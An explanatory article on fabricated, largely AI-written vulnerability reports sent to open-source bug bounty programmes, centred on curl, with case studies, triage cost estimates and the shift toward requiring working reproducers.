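# AI-written bug bounty reports and the demand for proof

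## How vulnerability reporting and bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing offer by the makers of a piece of software to pay anyone who finds a security flaw in it and tells them privately. Software companies have run bug bounty programmes for decades, as have some open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change. In 2024 and 2025 these programmes began to attract large numbers of fabricated reports, in which the central claim is invented, usually by a language model. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, call such reports "AI slop". Several projects and bounty programmes responded with a proof requirement, under which a report gets no reward or full review until its sender supplies something that triggers the flaw on another person's machine.

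The best-documented case is curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, partly because the project's policy is to publish the reports it receives, including false ones. Developers mostly know curl as a command-line tool, but most copies are of its library, libcurl, which other programs use to transfer data. Daniel Stenberg started the project in 1996 and still leads it. He told the analyst Kate Holterhoff, in *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, that curl is in phones, cars, fridges, printers and light bulbs, among other things. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported Stenberg's estimate of up to 30 billion copies, all running some version of a code base that now has about 180,000 lines. No company owns curl. A security team of seven long-standing maintainers, including Stenberg, reads the vulnerability reports. As of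 2025, Stenberg was the only one of them working on curl full time.

### From private report to public advisory

Researchers normally tell a program's makers about a flaw before they tell anyone else. The reason, according to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, is that announcing a flaw without a remedy can put attackers ahead of the people who need protecting. CERT/CC, which wrote the guide and helps researchers and software makers coordinate, divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor who checks and repairs the product, and deployers who install the repair.

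A flaw that the curl project fixed in October 2023 went through this whole process in eleven days. It was in curl's support for SOCKS5, a protocol for sending traffic through an intermediate computer called a proxy. A user can have the proxy look up the address for a host name, but SOCKS5 allows names of at most 255 bytes. For longer names, curl switched to looking up the address locally and recorded the switch in a variable. Stenberg (2023) explained in *how i made a heap overflow in curl* that the function ran again each time it had to wait for the proxy, and that every run reset the variable. If the proxy was slow enough, the switch was lost and curl copied the whole name into a block of memory that held 16 kilobytes by default. The name could be up to 65,535 bytes long, and the excess overwrote whatever lay next to the block. An attacker could trigger this from a web server by redirecting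 the victim's program to an address with a very long host name.

Jay Satiro, posting as raysatiro, reported a vulnerability in curl on 30 September 2023 through HackerOne, a company whose website lets outsiders file reports that only the project's security team can read. His report, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), went through the code step by step, listed the four conditions the bug required, gave commands for crashing curl and included a patch.

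The team then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is true and new, whether it describes a vulnerability and, if so, how severe the vulnerability is. Someone on the team first writes back to confirm that a human has seen the report. Then the team reads code and protocol specifications, tries the reporter's steps and asks questions. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, written about five and a half years into the programme, gives 36 hours as the typical time from filing to a confident decision that a problem was real. Severity causes more argument, because reporters usually rate their own findings several degrees higher than the team does. curl uses four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and the team rated Satiro's finding High.

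Once the team accepts a report, it works with the reporter to develop a fix and draft an advisory, a public notice of what the flaw does, which versions have it and how to fix it. The team also gives the flaw a CVE, a public identifier that ensures everyone is discussing the same flaw. The international CVE Program authorises certain organisations, including curl, to assign these numbers. On 3 October, Stenberg (2023) privately alerted the Linux distributions, the projects and companies that package curl for their own users, in *CVE-2023-38545 curl SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow*. The flaw already had its CVE by then. Curl released the repaired version and the advisory, *CVE-2023-38545 SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), together on 11 October, and it was then up to everyone who had curl installed to update it.

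Under its current policy, curl keeps only High and Critical problems private until the release. For less severe problems, the team asks the reporter to continue in the public issue tracker.

Finally, the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, paid Satiro $4,660 and the curl project $1,165. That was the largest reward for a curl flaw up to then. The flaw had been in released code for 1,315 days, and none of the project's automatic code analysers had detected it.

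### Bugs, vulnerabilities and evidence

A bug is any fault in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm the project has promised to prevent. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) formally defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the same rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count. Because what counts depends partly on what a project has promised, an accurate bug report can earn nothing. curl does not treat a small memory leak as a vulnerability, on the grounds that any long-running application already has to cope with growing memory use. It also does not accept faults that appear only when a programmer uses the library in a way the documentation rules out.

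Evidence for a fault also varies in strength. A reproducer, or proof of concept, is an input, script or program that makes the fault happen on someone else's machine. An exploit is a reproducer that also achieves something an attacker wants, such as running code the attacker chose.

Satiro supplied a reproducer: a one-line web server that answered every request with a redirect to a host name of 65,535 letter As, and a curl command to run repeatedly through a distant proxy until the program crashed. The command also capped the download speed, because the curl command-line tool normally reserves a block of memory large enough to hold the name and shrinks it only when the user sets a low speed limit. When curl crashed, it was trying to read from memory address 0x41414141. The letter A is 41 in hexadecimal, so text from the attacker's server had ended up where the program expected an address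 of its own. That is a bad sign, but still some way from a working attack. Satiro called running code remotely only "possible", and thought it much harder on copies of curl that restrict which characters a host name may contain.

Memory faults do not always announce themselves with a crash. A program can write past the end of a block and carry on for some time as if nothing had happened. Developers who want to catch the fault at the moment it occurs can build the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to the compiled code and typically makes it run at half speed. The manual, Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, has a small example in which a program reserves room for 100 integers, releases it and then reads one of them anyway. The detector halts the program at that read and prints an error report:

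- The first line has the type of fault, "heap-use-after-free", and the memory address involved. (The heap is the pool of memory that a program draws on while it runs.)
- Next come the size of the access, a read of four bytes, and the chain of function calls that led to it, with the source file and line number.
- A further line places the bad address four bytes inside a 400-byte block.
- Two more chains of calls show where the program released the block and where it had first reserved it.

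A maintainer can check each of these lines against the source code. Clang's developers expect no false alarms from the tool. It stops at the first error because corrupted memory can make any later message misleading. But anyone can type such output into a report, so a maintainer who wants to be certain has to run the reproducer.

### What curl paid

Stenberg announced the bounty in *the curl hackerone bug bounty* on 22 April 2019. The original terms, curl's *BUG BOUNTY*, set maximum rewards of $500 for a Low flaw, $1,000 for Medium, $1,500 for High and $2,000 for Critical. The project paid only after it had fixed and announced the flaw. The money came from donations, and the team spent it carefully, paying six rewards in the first year that averaged $233.

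By September 2021 curl had paid out almost $17,000. The Internet Bug Bounty, which collects money from large companies to reward flaws found in widely used software, then took over the payments. Stenberg (2021), in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program*, said that curl's team alone would still decide what counted as a security problem. Rewards rose after the change. By late 2024 a Low finding brought roughly $500, a Medium one $2,500 and a High one almost $5,000, and the project received a fifth of the fund's money for each flaw. The advertised top reward reached $10,000, for a Critical flaw. Nobody collected it, because curl confirmed no Critical flaw while the programme ran. Brockmeier quotes Stenberg blaming the $10,000 figure for the habit of labelling every report critical.

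The programme closed on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. By Stenberg's final count, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. The Stack found only $16,300 on curl's HackerOne profile. That is close to what the project had spent before the outside fund began paying, so the profile probably leaves out the fund's payments.

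A few people found many of the bugs. The five most successful reporters earned 44 of curl's first 69 rewards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. A false report earned no reward, but team members still had to spend time reading it.

### Effort as a screen

Most reports were not accepted as vulnerabilities, even long before language models were involved. Stenberg published running totals at several points, and the confirmed rate, the share of reports that the project accepted as vulnerabilities, was never high.

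| Total since April 2019, as of | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 112 | 6 (5%) | not published | not published |
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Autumn 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |

Stenberg later estimated that "somewhere north of 15%" of reports in the years before 2025 were confirmed, or, in a talk, about one in six. The first year's rate was lower and pulled down the average. Without that year, 58 of 303 reports up to January 2024 were confirmed, or 19%.

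The confirmed rate in that first year was 5%, about as low as the rate that later helped to end the programme, but it did little harm. The team quickly rejected around 80% of the reports as outside the rules. Many people reported that anyone could edit the project's wiki, which Stenberg considers a fundamental feature of a wiki. Others had worked out what server software the website ran on. Some reporters ran an automatic scanner over the code and forwarded the results unread. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, from January 2024, calls these people "luck seekers" and says their reports had rarely wasted much of the team's time, since each normally took only a few minutes.

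So the confirmed rate alone is a poor measure of a project's workload. A project can cope with nineteen bad reports in twenty if the bad ones are easy to spot, and before language models they mostly were. Writing a plausible report required knowing the protocol and reading the code, and the reporter would usually have tested the idea too. Stenberg doesn't say how long this took, but a report like Satiro's must have taken hours at least, and someone who spent that long had many chances to notice a mistake. Some successful reporters also wrote their own fuzzers, programs that feed code large amounts of malformed input, for parts of curl that the project's own fuzzers had missed. Others looked for gaps in earlier fixes.

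Maintainers could therefore treat visible effort as a rough sign that a report had substance, and use it to decide how much time to give the report. The wider field's norms rested on the same assumption. CERT/CC advises software makers to presume good intentions in anyone who has taken the time and effort to contact them, and warns against treating reporters with suspicion.

A determined person could always write a long, well-argued report about a vulnerability that didn't exist, and the team took far longer to dismiss such a report than a crude one. But few people bothered, because it took a lot of work and wouldn't earn a reward. Holterhoff quotes Stenberg describing the reporter's investment as "a built-in sort of balance", which disappeared once a chatbot could supply the length, detail and confident tone in a moment. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty turned out to be real, and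 the false ones took much longer to dismiss than earlier false reports had.

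## What fabricated reports contain and what they cost to refute

The oldest entry on curl's public list of fabricated reports concerns the SOCKS5 flaw that Satiro had found. On 10 October 2023, the day before curl published its advisory, a HackerOne user falsely reported that the code changes for the flaw were already on the internet. According to Stenberg, the report made up this leak by combining details from older flaws, whose fixes were public. The user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the team closed the report without much work.

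A report that arrived on the morning of 28 December 2023 took until the afternoon to dismiss. The sender, who had a decent reputation on HackerOne, claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, had a buffer overflow, the type of memory fault that Satiro had found. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg acknowledged the report, spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, and then asked where it was. The sender's answers contained more fabrications. A few days later, Stenberg published both cases as a warning that the better a false report looks, the longer it takes to dismiss.

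Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation and helps triage reports for several widely used Python projects, noticed the same trend in late 2024. In *Slop security reports for open source* (2024), he suggested language models, faulty scanner results and reporters' lack of critical thinking as causes. Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024) quotes an example in which a tool flagged urllib3, a Python library for web requests, for using SSLv2, an obsolete and insecure encryption protocol, when the code actually turns SSLv2 off.

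Larson thought secrecy made matters worse. Because security reports are sensitive, maintainers hesitate to compare notes or ask for help, so people on thousands of projects may each face the problem alone. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* reported his advice to put as little effort into the answer as the sender had put into the report, by briefly asking for more justification and closing it. That helps with reports that look suspicious from the start, but the WebSocket report didn't look suspicious at first.

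### The HTTP/3 report

Stenberg's standard example is HackerOne report 3125832, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, sent by evilginx (2025) on 4 May 2025. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, carries many separate transfers, called streams, over one connection. The report describes a malicious server that tells curl 8.13.0 that streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. Handling this loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it, or even let the attacker run code.

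HTTP/3 dropped dependencies between streams, but the idea has some basis in HTTP/2, the previous version, which allows them. curl later turned out to have a real memory fault in its support for that HTTP/2 feature. The advisory, curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), names the options a programmer has to use and the two function calls that must follow, and memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer detect the fault.

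The report came with an unusual amount of supporting material. It began with instructions for downloading aioquic, a real Python implementation of HTTP/3, and a patch that added a function for sending the circular dependency. A script for the malicious server was supposed to open a series of streams, send 65,535 letter As on each, send the circular dependency and finish with the text "TRIGGER_MEMORY_CORRUPTION". A second script started the server and pointed curl at it. The report also included a rule for detecting the attack in network traffic and advice on hardening software against it.

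The main evidence was a session in GDB, a debugger. A debugger pauses a program and shows the contents of its memory and of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. In the session, curl crashed inside the function ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, and one register contained 0x4141414141414141, or eight letter As. Satiro's genuine crash had left the same kind of trace, and a maintainer who sees it will normally take the report seriously.

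All of this evidence was invented. According to the slides for the talk that Brockmeier reported on, the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. The function's name was plausible, though, because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections.

With hindsight, the text contains some clues. The heading above the crash is "Expected Output", which suits a prediction better than a record. The loop in the server script would open 50 streams, but the comment above it gives the number as 100. The patch identifies two versions of a file as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, though such identifiers usually look random. None of these clues is conclusive, because real researchers also write careless comments and tidy up their output.

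The team first noticed that the patch did not fit current versions of aioquic, and asked about it. According to Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, the reply explained what a cyclic dependency is, which nobody had asked, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch, but did not include the new patch the team had requested. Harry Sintonen, curl's most successful bounty hunter, also examined the report. *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, which Sintonen posted as harrysintonen, notes that when such senders are challenged about missing functions, they refer to some older or newer version of the software and cite version identifiers that do not exist either.

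Curl closed the report as "not applicable" and published it the same day. Even so, Stenberg said in his talk that he had "wasted far too much time" on it, which he attributed to inexperience.

Refuting the report could take time because every failed check had an innocent explanation, and the team had to rule out each one before it could safely dismiss a report of remote code execution. Searching curl's source code for the function takes seconds and finds nothing, but the function could be in a library that curl relies on, or in another version of that library. If the patch does not apply, the maintainer may have the wrong copy of aioquic. Even a reproducer that runs without causing a crash does not prove the report false, because real flaws can depend on unusual conditions. Satiro's crash, for example, needed a slow proxy and a cap on the download speed. A reproducer that ran would have let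 the team test the claim directly, but evilginx never supplied one.

The New Stack reported that a software engineer, Randy Clinton, found over $1,900 in apparent rewards to the same account from other organisations on HackerOne, including Adobe and Starbucks. Sintonen concluded that some companies pay for fabricated reports because it is cheaper than hiring an expert to analyse them. That is possible, but neither Clinton nor Sintonen showed that the reports behind those payments were false.

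### Other kinds of fabrication

*AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, the list of fabricated reports that Stenberg posts as bagder, grew from 21 entries in mid-July 2025 to 36 by 23 November. It includes only reports sent to the bounty programme, and he left out several others that he found highly suspicious. Some entries, such as the HTTP/3 report, describe attacks on code that does not exist, while in others the sender misinterpreted real code.

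A common error is to present a harmless function call as an overflow. Five of the 36 titles mention strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination. Tutorials warn beginners about strcpy for that reason, but a call to it is safe if the program has already reserved enough room for the text. *Buffer overflow in strcpy* (rootgh0st, 2024) reported such a call as a Critical vulnerability in curl.

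The debugger output in that report looks genuine, but it shows an ordinary pause rather than a crash. The program had stopped inside strcpy while OpenSSL, an encryption library that curl uses, was duplicating a piece of text. OpenSSL's duplicating function measures the text and reserves a block of memory of the right size before copying it. rootgh0st claimed that the text was overflowing the stack, the area of memory where a program records which code to return to after each function call. But the register values in the report show that strcpy was writing to address 0x472cf0, while the stack was at 0x7fffffffd988, in a different part of memory.

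The report also included an exploit, a short C program that fills 72 bytes of its own 128-byte buffer, so nothing overflows. It then prints "Sending payload..." and opens a command shell, which any program may do. Someone who compiled and ran it would get a shell and might briefly think the attack had worked, but the program never runs curl.

HackerOne told The Stack that the sender of one such report might have found strcpy in the code and, without understanding it, had a language model write the report and the follow-up replies.

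Some senders repackage existing reports. Within four weeks of curl publishing the strcpy report, a different account submitted it again. The new version, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution* (tix01, 2024), has the same chain of function calls, register values and memory addresses, though a separate debugger session would be unlikely to match every digit. The wording is different, and the exploit is replaced by six steps such as "Provide oversized input", none of which includes a curl command. Other senders borrowed from real discoveries. A report from May 2025 is titled "HTTP/2 CONTINUATION Flood Vulnerability", which is the name of an attack on HTTP/2 software that Bartek Nowotarski had found. Coopersmith (2024) had circulated a public notice about it more than a year earlier.

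A report can also point to real code that users never run. *Buffer Overflow in curl MQTT Test Server* (drdee-hackerone, 2025) reported an overflow in a small server that curl's developers use to test support for MQTT, a messaging protocol. An overflow there would at most be an ordinary bug, because an attacker would have to connect to a program that runs only during curl's tests.

Some reports describe a documented feature as a leak. One on the list is titled "Local File Disclosure via file:// Protocol in cURL", but file:// addresses are meant for reading local files. Stenberg's slides cite this as an example of a mistake people also make without AI.

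The work needed to refute a report depends on what it claims. A maintainer can often dismiss a report about test code or a documented feature from the title alone. To refute the strcpy report, someone had to follow one function call and read one short program. Reports about code that doesn't exist are likely to take longest, because there is no code to read that would show the sender's mistake.

### Reporters who relay questions to a chatbot

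When a report is unclear, the team asks the reporter about it. A reporter who saw a crash can go back to the machine and check which version was running, how they had built it and what it printed. Someone who only pasted a chatbot's text, whom Stenberg's slides call "just a copy-and-paste proxy", has nothing to check and often pastes the team's question into the chatbot too.

Asking the sender questions is normally a quick way to settle a doubtful report, but with an AI-written report each question can add to the work. The answer is new text from the model, and it may include functions, versions or attack steps that were not in the original report, which the team then has to check too. Stenberg has found that such replies are long, full of apologies and easily go off in another direction. heise online's *To the point of burnout* described a sender who contradicted themselves when a maintainer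 pointed out errors.

Stenberg told Purdy that one sender accidentally pasted the prompt into the report, which showed that it ended with "and make it sound alarming". But he thinks many senders sincerely believe they have found something. They asked a chatbot for a security problem, it produced one, and they had no way to tell it was false.

### Style as evidence

By 2026 Stenberg had collected several signs that a language model had written a report. The text is too polite, the English is perfect, and the title has capitals on every main word. The report uses dashes, emoji and many bullet points. The first message is also too long, whereas in earlier years maintainers had to coax reporters into writing more.

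These signs are weak evidence that a report is false. Stenberg wrote in January 2024 that people with poor English find real vulnerabilities and that he saw nothing wrong with their using AI to translate or phrase a report. Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, told Purdy that report quality was rising overall as AI helped researchers write more clearly, especially in a second language. A careful human report, such as Satiro's, can also look much like an AI-written one.

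The signs also miss some fabricated reports. The second strcpy report, for example, contains the typo "Thid bug". Stenberg (2025) complains in *Death by a thousand slops* about growing numbers of "human slop" reports, which the team often suspected came from AI but could not immediately identify as such.

A polished style was probably a better sign of fabrication in May 2025 than it is now. Stenberg had not seen a single valid report made with AI help by then, so at curl the style did coincide with false claims. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides from October 2026, describes the newer reports as polished and professional too, although few of them were fabricated by then.

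### Triage hours

In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had been receiving about two security reports a week so far that year. About 20% were fabricated, and about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, spending perhaps 30 minutes each and sometimes as long as three hours.

One report therefore took between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour) and 12 (four people for three hours). At two reports a week, that comes to between 3 and 24 person-hours. The more telling figure is how much time the team spent for each real vulnerability that it learned of:

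| | 15% confirmed | 5% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per genuine vulnerability | about 7 | 20 |
| Person-hours, if each report takes 1.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Person-hours, if each report takes 12 | 80 | 240 |

The upper figures are too high for an average, because Stenberg gave three hours as an occasional maximum. The 15% column probably also overstates the time spent in earlier years, when the team dismissed most bad reports within minutes. If so, the hours per vulnerability increased more than threefold.

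Even the lower figures are large for a team of volunteers. Stenberg could lose three hours and still get other things done, but he pointed out that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project. Eight of these reports arrived in the week before he wrote. With three or four people on each, every member of the seven-person team would have had to look at about four. At half an hour each, those four would take two of a volunteer's three hours, and a single difficult report would take all three.

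The curl team puts security reports ahead of almost everything else, so a false report delays fixes for ordinary bugs without making the software any safer. Stenberg's slides also mention lost sleep, harm to mental health and the risk that a tired team will reject a real report.

A false claim that becomes a CVE can also burden people outside the team. Security Boulevard quotes a developer who had to release a new version of a library to "fix" a vulnerability that did not exist. Automatic tools had alerted the library's users to the CVE before anyone had analysed it, and the users kept asking for a solution. The developer found it easier to publish a pointless update than to get the record corrected.

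It is less clear how much of the fall in curl's confirmed rate was due to fabricated reports. Adding enough fabricated reports to make up a fifth of the total would lower a 15% confirmed rate only to 12%, but the rate in early July was about 5%. That figure was based on few cases, since two reports a week from January would total about 54, with only about three genuine vulnerabilities. However, Stenberg later gave a rate below 5% for 2025 onwards.

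Most of the drop therefore needs another explanation, or the 20% figure was too low. Stenberg has suggested both. Researchers may have found the easiest flaws in the programme's first five years. He also suspected that AI had misled the senders of many poor reports that were not obviously fabricated. By February 2026 he put the fabricated share at 30 to 70%, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. Fabricated reports alone could account for the whole fall at 70%, where the same calculation gives a confirmed rate of 4.5%, but not at 30%, where it gives 10.5%.

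### Why curl received so many

When Stenberg announced the end of curl's bounty in January 2026, he published a comparison made with HackerOne's help. Reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while reports to other open-source bounty programmes on HackerOne had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. These included the programmes for the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

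Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation. The money attracted real reports, but it also made it easy to submit bad ones at almost no risk. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but the user can open a new account the next week.

Money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ruby, Rails and Node were also paying bounties. The problem can also occur without a bounty. After Stenberg's talk in February 2026, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered one. Brockmeier also reports that many other projects contacted Stenberg about fabricated reports after he began complaining publicly.

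HackerOne's comparison covers the number of reports, not their quality, so a project whose total stays flat could still be receiving more fabricated reports and fewer good ones. Curl publishes rejected reports, which may have given later senders something to copy. The second strcpy report suggests this happened, but one copied report is weak evidence. Stenberg said the exact reason curl suffered more than others was still a matter for speculation and research.

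## Requiring a working reproducer

The HTTP/3 report had plenty of supporting material but never included anything curl's team could run to see the crash. If a project requires proof, the maintainer can close such a report or leave it unpaid until the reporter supplies a reproducer.

A language model can make up a crash log as easily as an explanation, because both are text. A maintainer who runs a reproducer on their own computer can see the result directly instead of relying on output supplied by the model or the sender.

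### Levels of evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence a report can offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A description in prose | Someone claims there is a fault | Everything, including whether the code exists |
| Pasted crash output | Little more than the description does | The output may be invented, or come from another program or version |
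| A script or input file | The maintainer has something to test | It may not run, or may do nothing to the software |
| A crash that the maintainer reproduces on an unmodified release | Something really fails on this input | The mistake may be in the reporter's test program, or the crash may be harmless |
| A crash that disappears with the proposed fix | The fix changes something the crash depends on | The fix may block one input and leave the fault in place |
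| An exploit | An attacker can gain something, at least in the tested setup | The setup may be one that few people use |

"Unmodified" here means the source code is exactly what the project published. Building it with AddressSanitizer changes the compiled program but not the source.

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that it is hard to judge a report by its text. The study gave language models 1,989 published HackerOne reports and asked whether each was valid. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid ones, and DeepSeek caught 44%. This is only indirect evidence about fabricated reports, because most of the errors involved reports that were out of scope or had very little text. Maintainers also know their own code far better than these models did.

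Pasted output can be fabricated, though it looks stronger than prose because few people would bother to invent so much detail by hand. The telltale letter As looked much the same in Satiro's genuine report and evilginx's fabricated one, but only Satiro supplied commands that the team could run.

A maintainer can test a report's claim by running its script, although a model can write a script that does nothing. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a guide for people reporting flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, therefore asks for both a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it happened. Python's *Security policy* suggests a script that exits with code 1 if the software is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. That result is easy to read, but a script that always exits with 1 would also appear to show a vulnerability, so someone has to check what the script does.

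If a reproducer stops triggering a bug after a fix, that is evidence about the cause. Kernel developers want a reproducer partly because they cannot tell whether a fix works without first seeing the problem. *ARVO* applies the same test on a large scale. It is a dataset of more than 6,100 vulnerabilities in 311 projects, drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. *ARVO* can rebuild the software and trigger each vulnerability in different versions, and it uses this to identify the patch that fixed the vulnerability automatically.

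An exploit is the most direct evidence of harm, but it usually also takes the most work to produce. Kernel developers call working exploits "extremely helpful" but do not require them.

### Checking a reproducer

In an invented example, someone reports an out-of-bounds write in version 2.4 of Pixread, a library for reading image files. According to the report, the function read_palette reserves room for 256 colours but copies the number specified in the file. The reporter attaches an image whose colour count is set to 300, a short C program that passes the image to the library, and a one-line fix.

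1. The maintainer gets the source code of version 2.4 from the project's own repository and looks for read_palette. If it isn't there, the maintainer searches other releases, because the reporter may have given the wrong version. If no release has ever contained the function, the report is almost certainly fabricated and the check can end.

2. The maintainer builds version 2.4 with AddressSanitizer, without using any compiled files or build scripts from the reporter.

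3. The maintainer reads the C program, then runs it in a disposable virtual machine that has no network access and holds no passwords. If nothing happens, the claim becomes less likely, but the crash may depend on a setting the reporter forgot to mention.

4. If the detector halts the program, the maintainer looks at whose code failed. Each colour takes four bytes, so a genuine fault would appear as a four-byte write just past the end of a 1,024-byte block. The detector also prints the chain of function calls that reserved the block. If that chain ends in read_palette, the library made the mistake. If it ends in the reporter's C program, that program may have handed the library a smaller block than the documentation requires.

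5. The maintainer applies the fix, rebuilds the library and runs the program again. The crash should stop and ordinary images should still load. The maintainer also tries a file that claims to have 400 colours, in case the fix only rejects the number 300.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. When a test program supplies a block that is too small, the bad write still happens inside the library, so the library's function appears at the top of the error report even though the reporter made the mistake.

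### Reproducers that mislead

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub account published dozens of vulnerability advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine built into other programs. The advisories had CVE numbers, and several had Critical severity scores in the US National Vulnerability Database. They also came with reproducers, which were database queries that supposedly made SQLite use memory it had already released.

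*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog checked six critical SQLite CVEs. They compared each claim with the official source code, built the official releases in isolated containers and ran the published queries unchanged, using AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. None of the six caused a crash.

| CVE | What the source code showed | What the query did |
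|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | The named function did not exist until 2025, after the stated release | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | The supposed fix did not exist; the file was identical before and after it | Stopped as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | The two cited lines were a comment and an unrelated request for memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | The named function did not exist in the stated release | Stopped at malformed JSON |
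| CVE-2026-51296 | The report cited line 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines | Stopped while reading JSON |
| CVE-2026-51304 | The function takes different arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer right after the release | Returned sorted results |

Three of the queries were ordinary and worked. The other three had errors in their SQL or JSON (a text format for data), so SQLite rejected them before it reached the code that was supposed to fail. Anyone who had run them first would have noticed that they did nothing harmful.

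Berger judged 54 of the account's 55 advisories completely fabricated; the remaining one described a real bug. JFrog blamed a language model, partly because GPTZero, an AI-text detector, flagged the advisories. Such detectors are unreliable, but the invented functions and line numbers are the same kind of error as in the fabricated curl reports. Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, adds that the Linux company SUSE checked many of the CVEs with the AI model Claude, which also classed them as fabricated.

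Looking for the code they described was enough to expose some of these claims. On the morning of 28 July, Nair (2026) opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, for the Linux distribution Fedora about another of the advisories. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev replied that the report was "completely bogus", in part because the stated version of SQLite did not have the code yet.

These reports got as far as they did because, as Berger points out, nobody has to supply a reproducer to get a CVE published. Hipp, who created SQLite, complained that MITRE, which receives many CVE requests, demands far more validation to remove a CVE than to issue one. By 31 July, Coopersmith was circulating a notice about the rejected reports to open-source security teams (*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, 2026).

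The SQLite queries were easy to dismiss once someone ran them. A reproducer that does produce a crash, or something that looks like one, can mislead a maintainer for longer. The C program in the strcpy report, for example, opened a command shell without running curl.

Some reproducers use the wrong version of the software. Linux kernel developers say that a significant share of the reports they receive describe bugs they have already fixed. They require an exact version number or commit (a recorded state of the source code) and do not accept "latest mainline", because its meaning changes from day to day. They also do not accept versions from Linux distributions, since distributions often change the code.

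A reporter may also have changed the software or built it in an unusual way. According to the kernel's guide, reporters should state any code changes the bug depends on. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, flaws that exist only in debugging builds are not security problems, nor are flaws in experimental features that are off by default.

Maintainers may not accept a detector's error report as sufficient proof of a bug. For *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, and maintainers rejected one because the failures appeared only with such detectors switched on. The bug may still have been real, because a program can write outside its memory without any visible effect.

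Liu and colleagues also tried to catch faults in their test programs, often called harnesses, before submitting anything. They reran every reproducer on the newest version. Their reviewers then checked whether the harness called the library's functions in the right order, followed the documented rules and handled memory correctly. A harness that overflows its own buffer should fail this review. The precaution seems justified because, in their wider study of open-source bug reports, maintainers rejected AI-made reproducers over four times as often as others.

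### Running a stranger's code

To check a reproducer, a maintainer has to run a stranger's program, possibly on a machine that holds passwords or details of unpublished vulnerabilities. The program could be malicious, or a model could have written it for a careless reporter who didn't notice that it deletes files.

For this reason, some projects limit what they accept. The kernel's developers take source code, shell scripts and disk images, but not programs supplied only in compiled form. Python's team refuses binary files, notebooks and anything else it cannot safely review. If a bug needs a specially constructed binary file as input, the reporter has to send a script that builds the file.

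Reading the code first helps, but a maintainer can miss something, so isolation also matters. JFrog used containers, which keep a program's files and processes apart from the rest of the machine. But containers share the host's kernel, so a reproducer for a kernel bug needs a separate virtual machine or a spare computer.

Reproducers can also help attackers if they become public before a fix is ready. The kernel's developers tell reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. They ask these reporters to say in the public report that a reproducer exists, and to send it privately only if a maintainer requests it. This keeps the reproducer away from attackers, but the first message may then contain only a claim to have one, which a model could also invent, so the requirement helps only after the maintainer asks for the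 reproducer.

### Who requires a reproducer

GitHub tightened the rules of its bug bounty programme on 15 May 2026. *Raising the bar* requires "a working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact", and treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. This goes beyond a reproducer and comes close to demanding an exploit. Researchers may use AI, but they have to check its output before submitting it. GitHub said it had always expected this standard and was now applying it more strictly.

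GitHub also lists screenshots and terminal output as supporting evidence, although both are easy to fabricate. Fabrication may matter less for GitHub than for curl, because most of what GitHub protects is an online service it runs itself. Its staff can repeat the reporter's steps there without building an old release.

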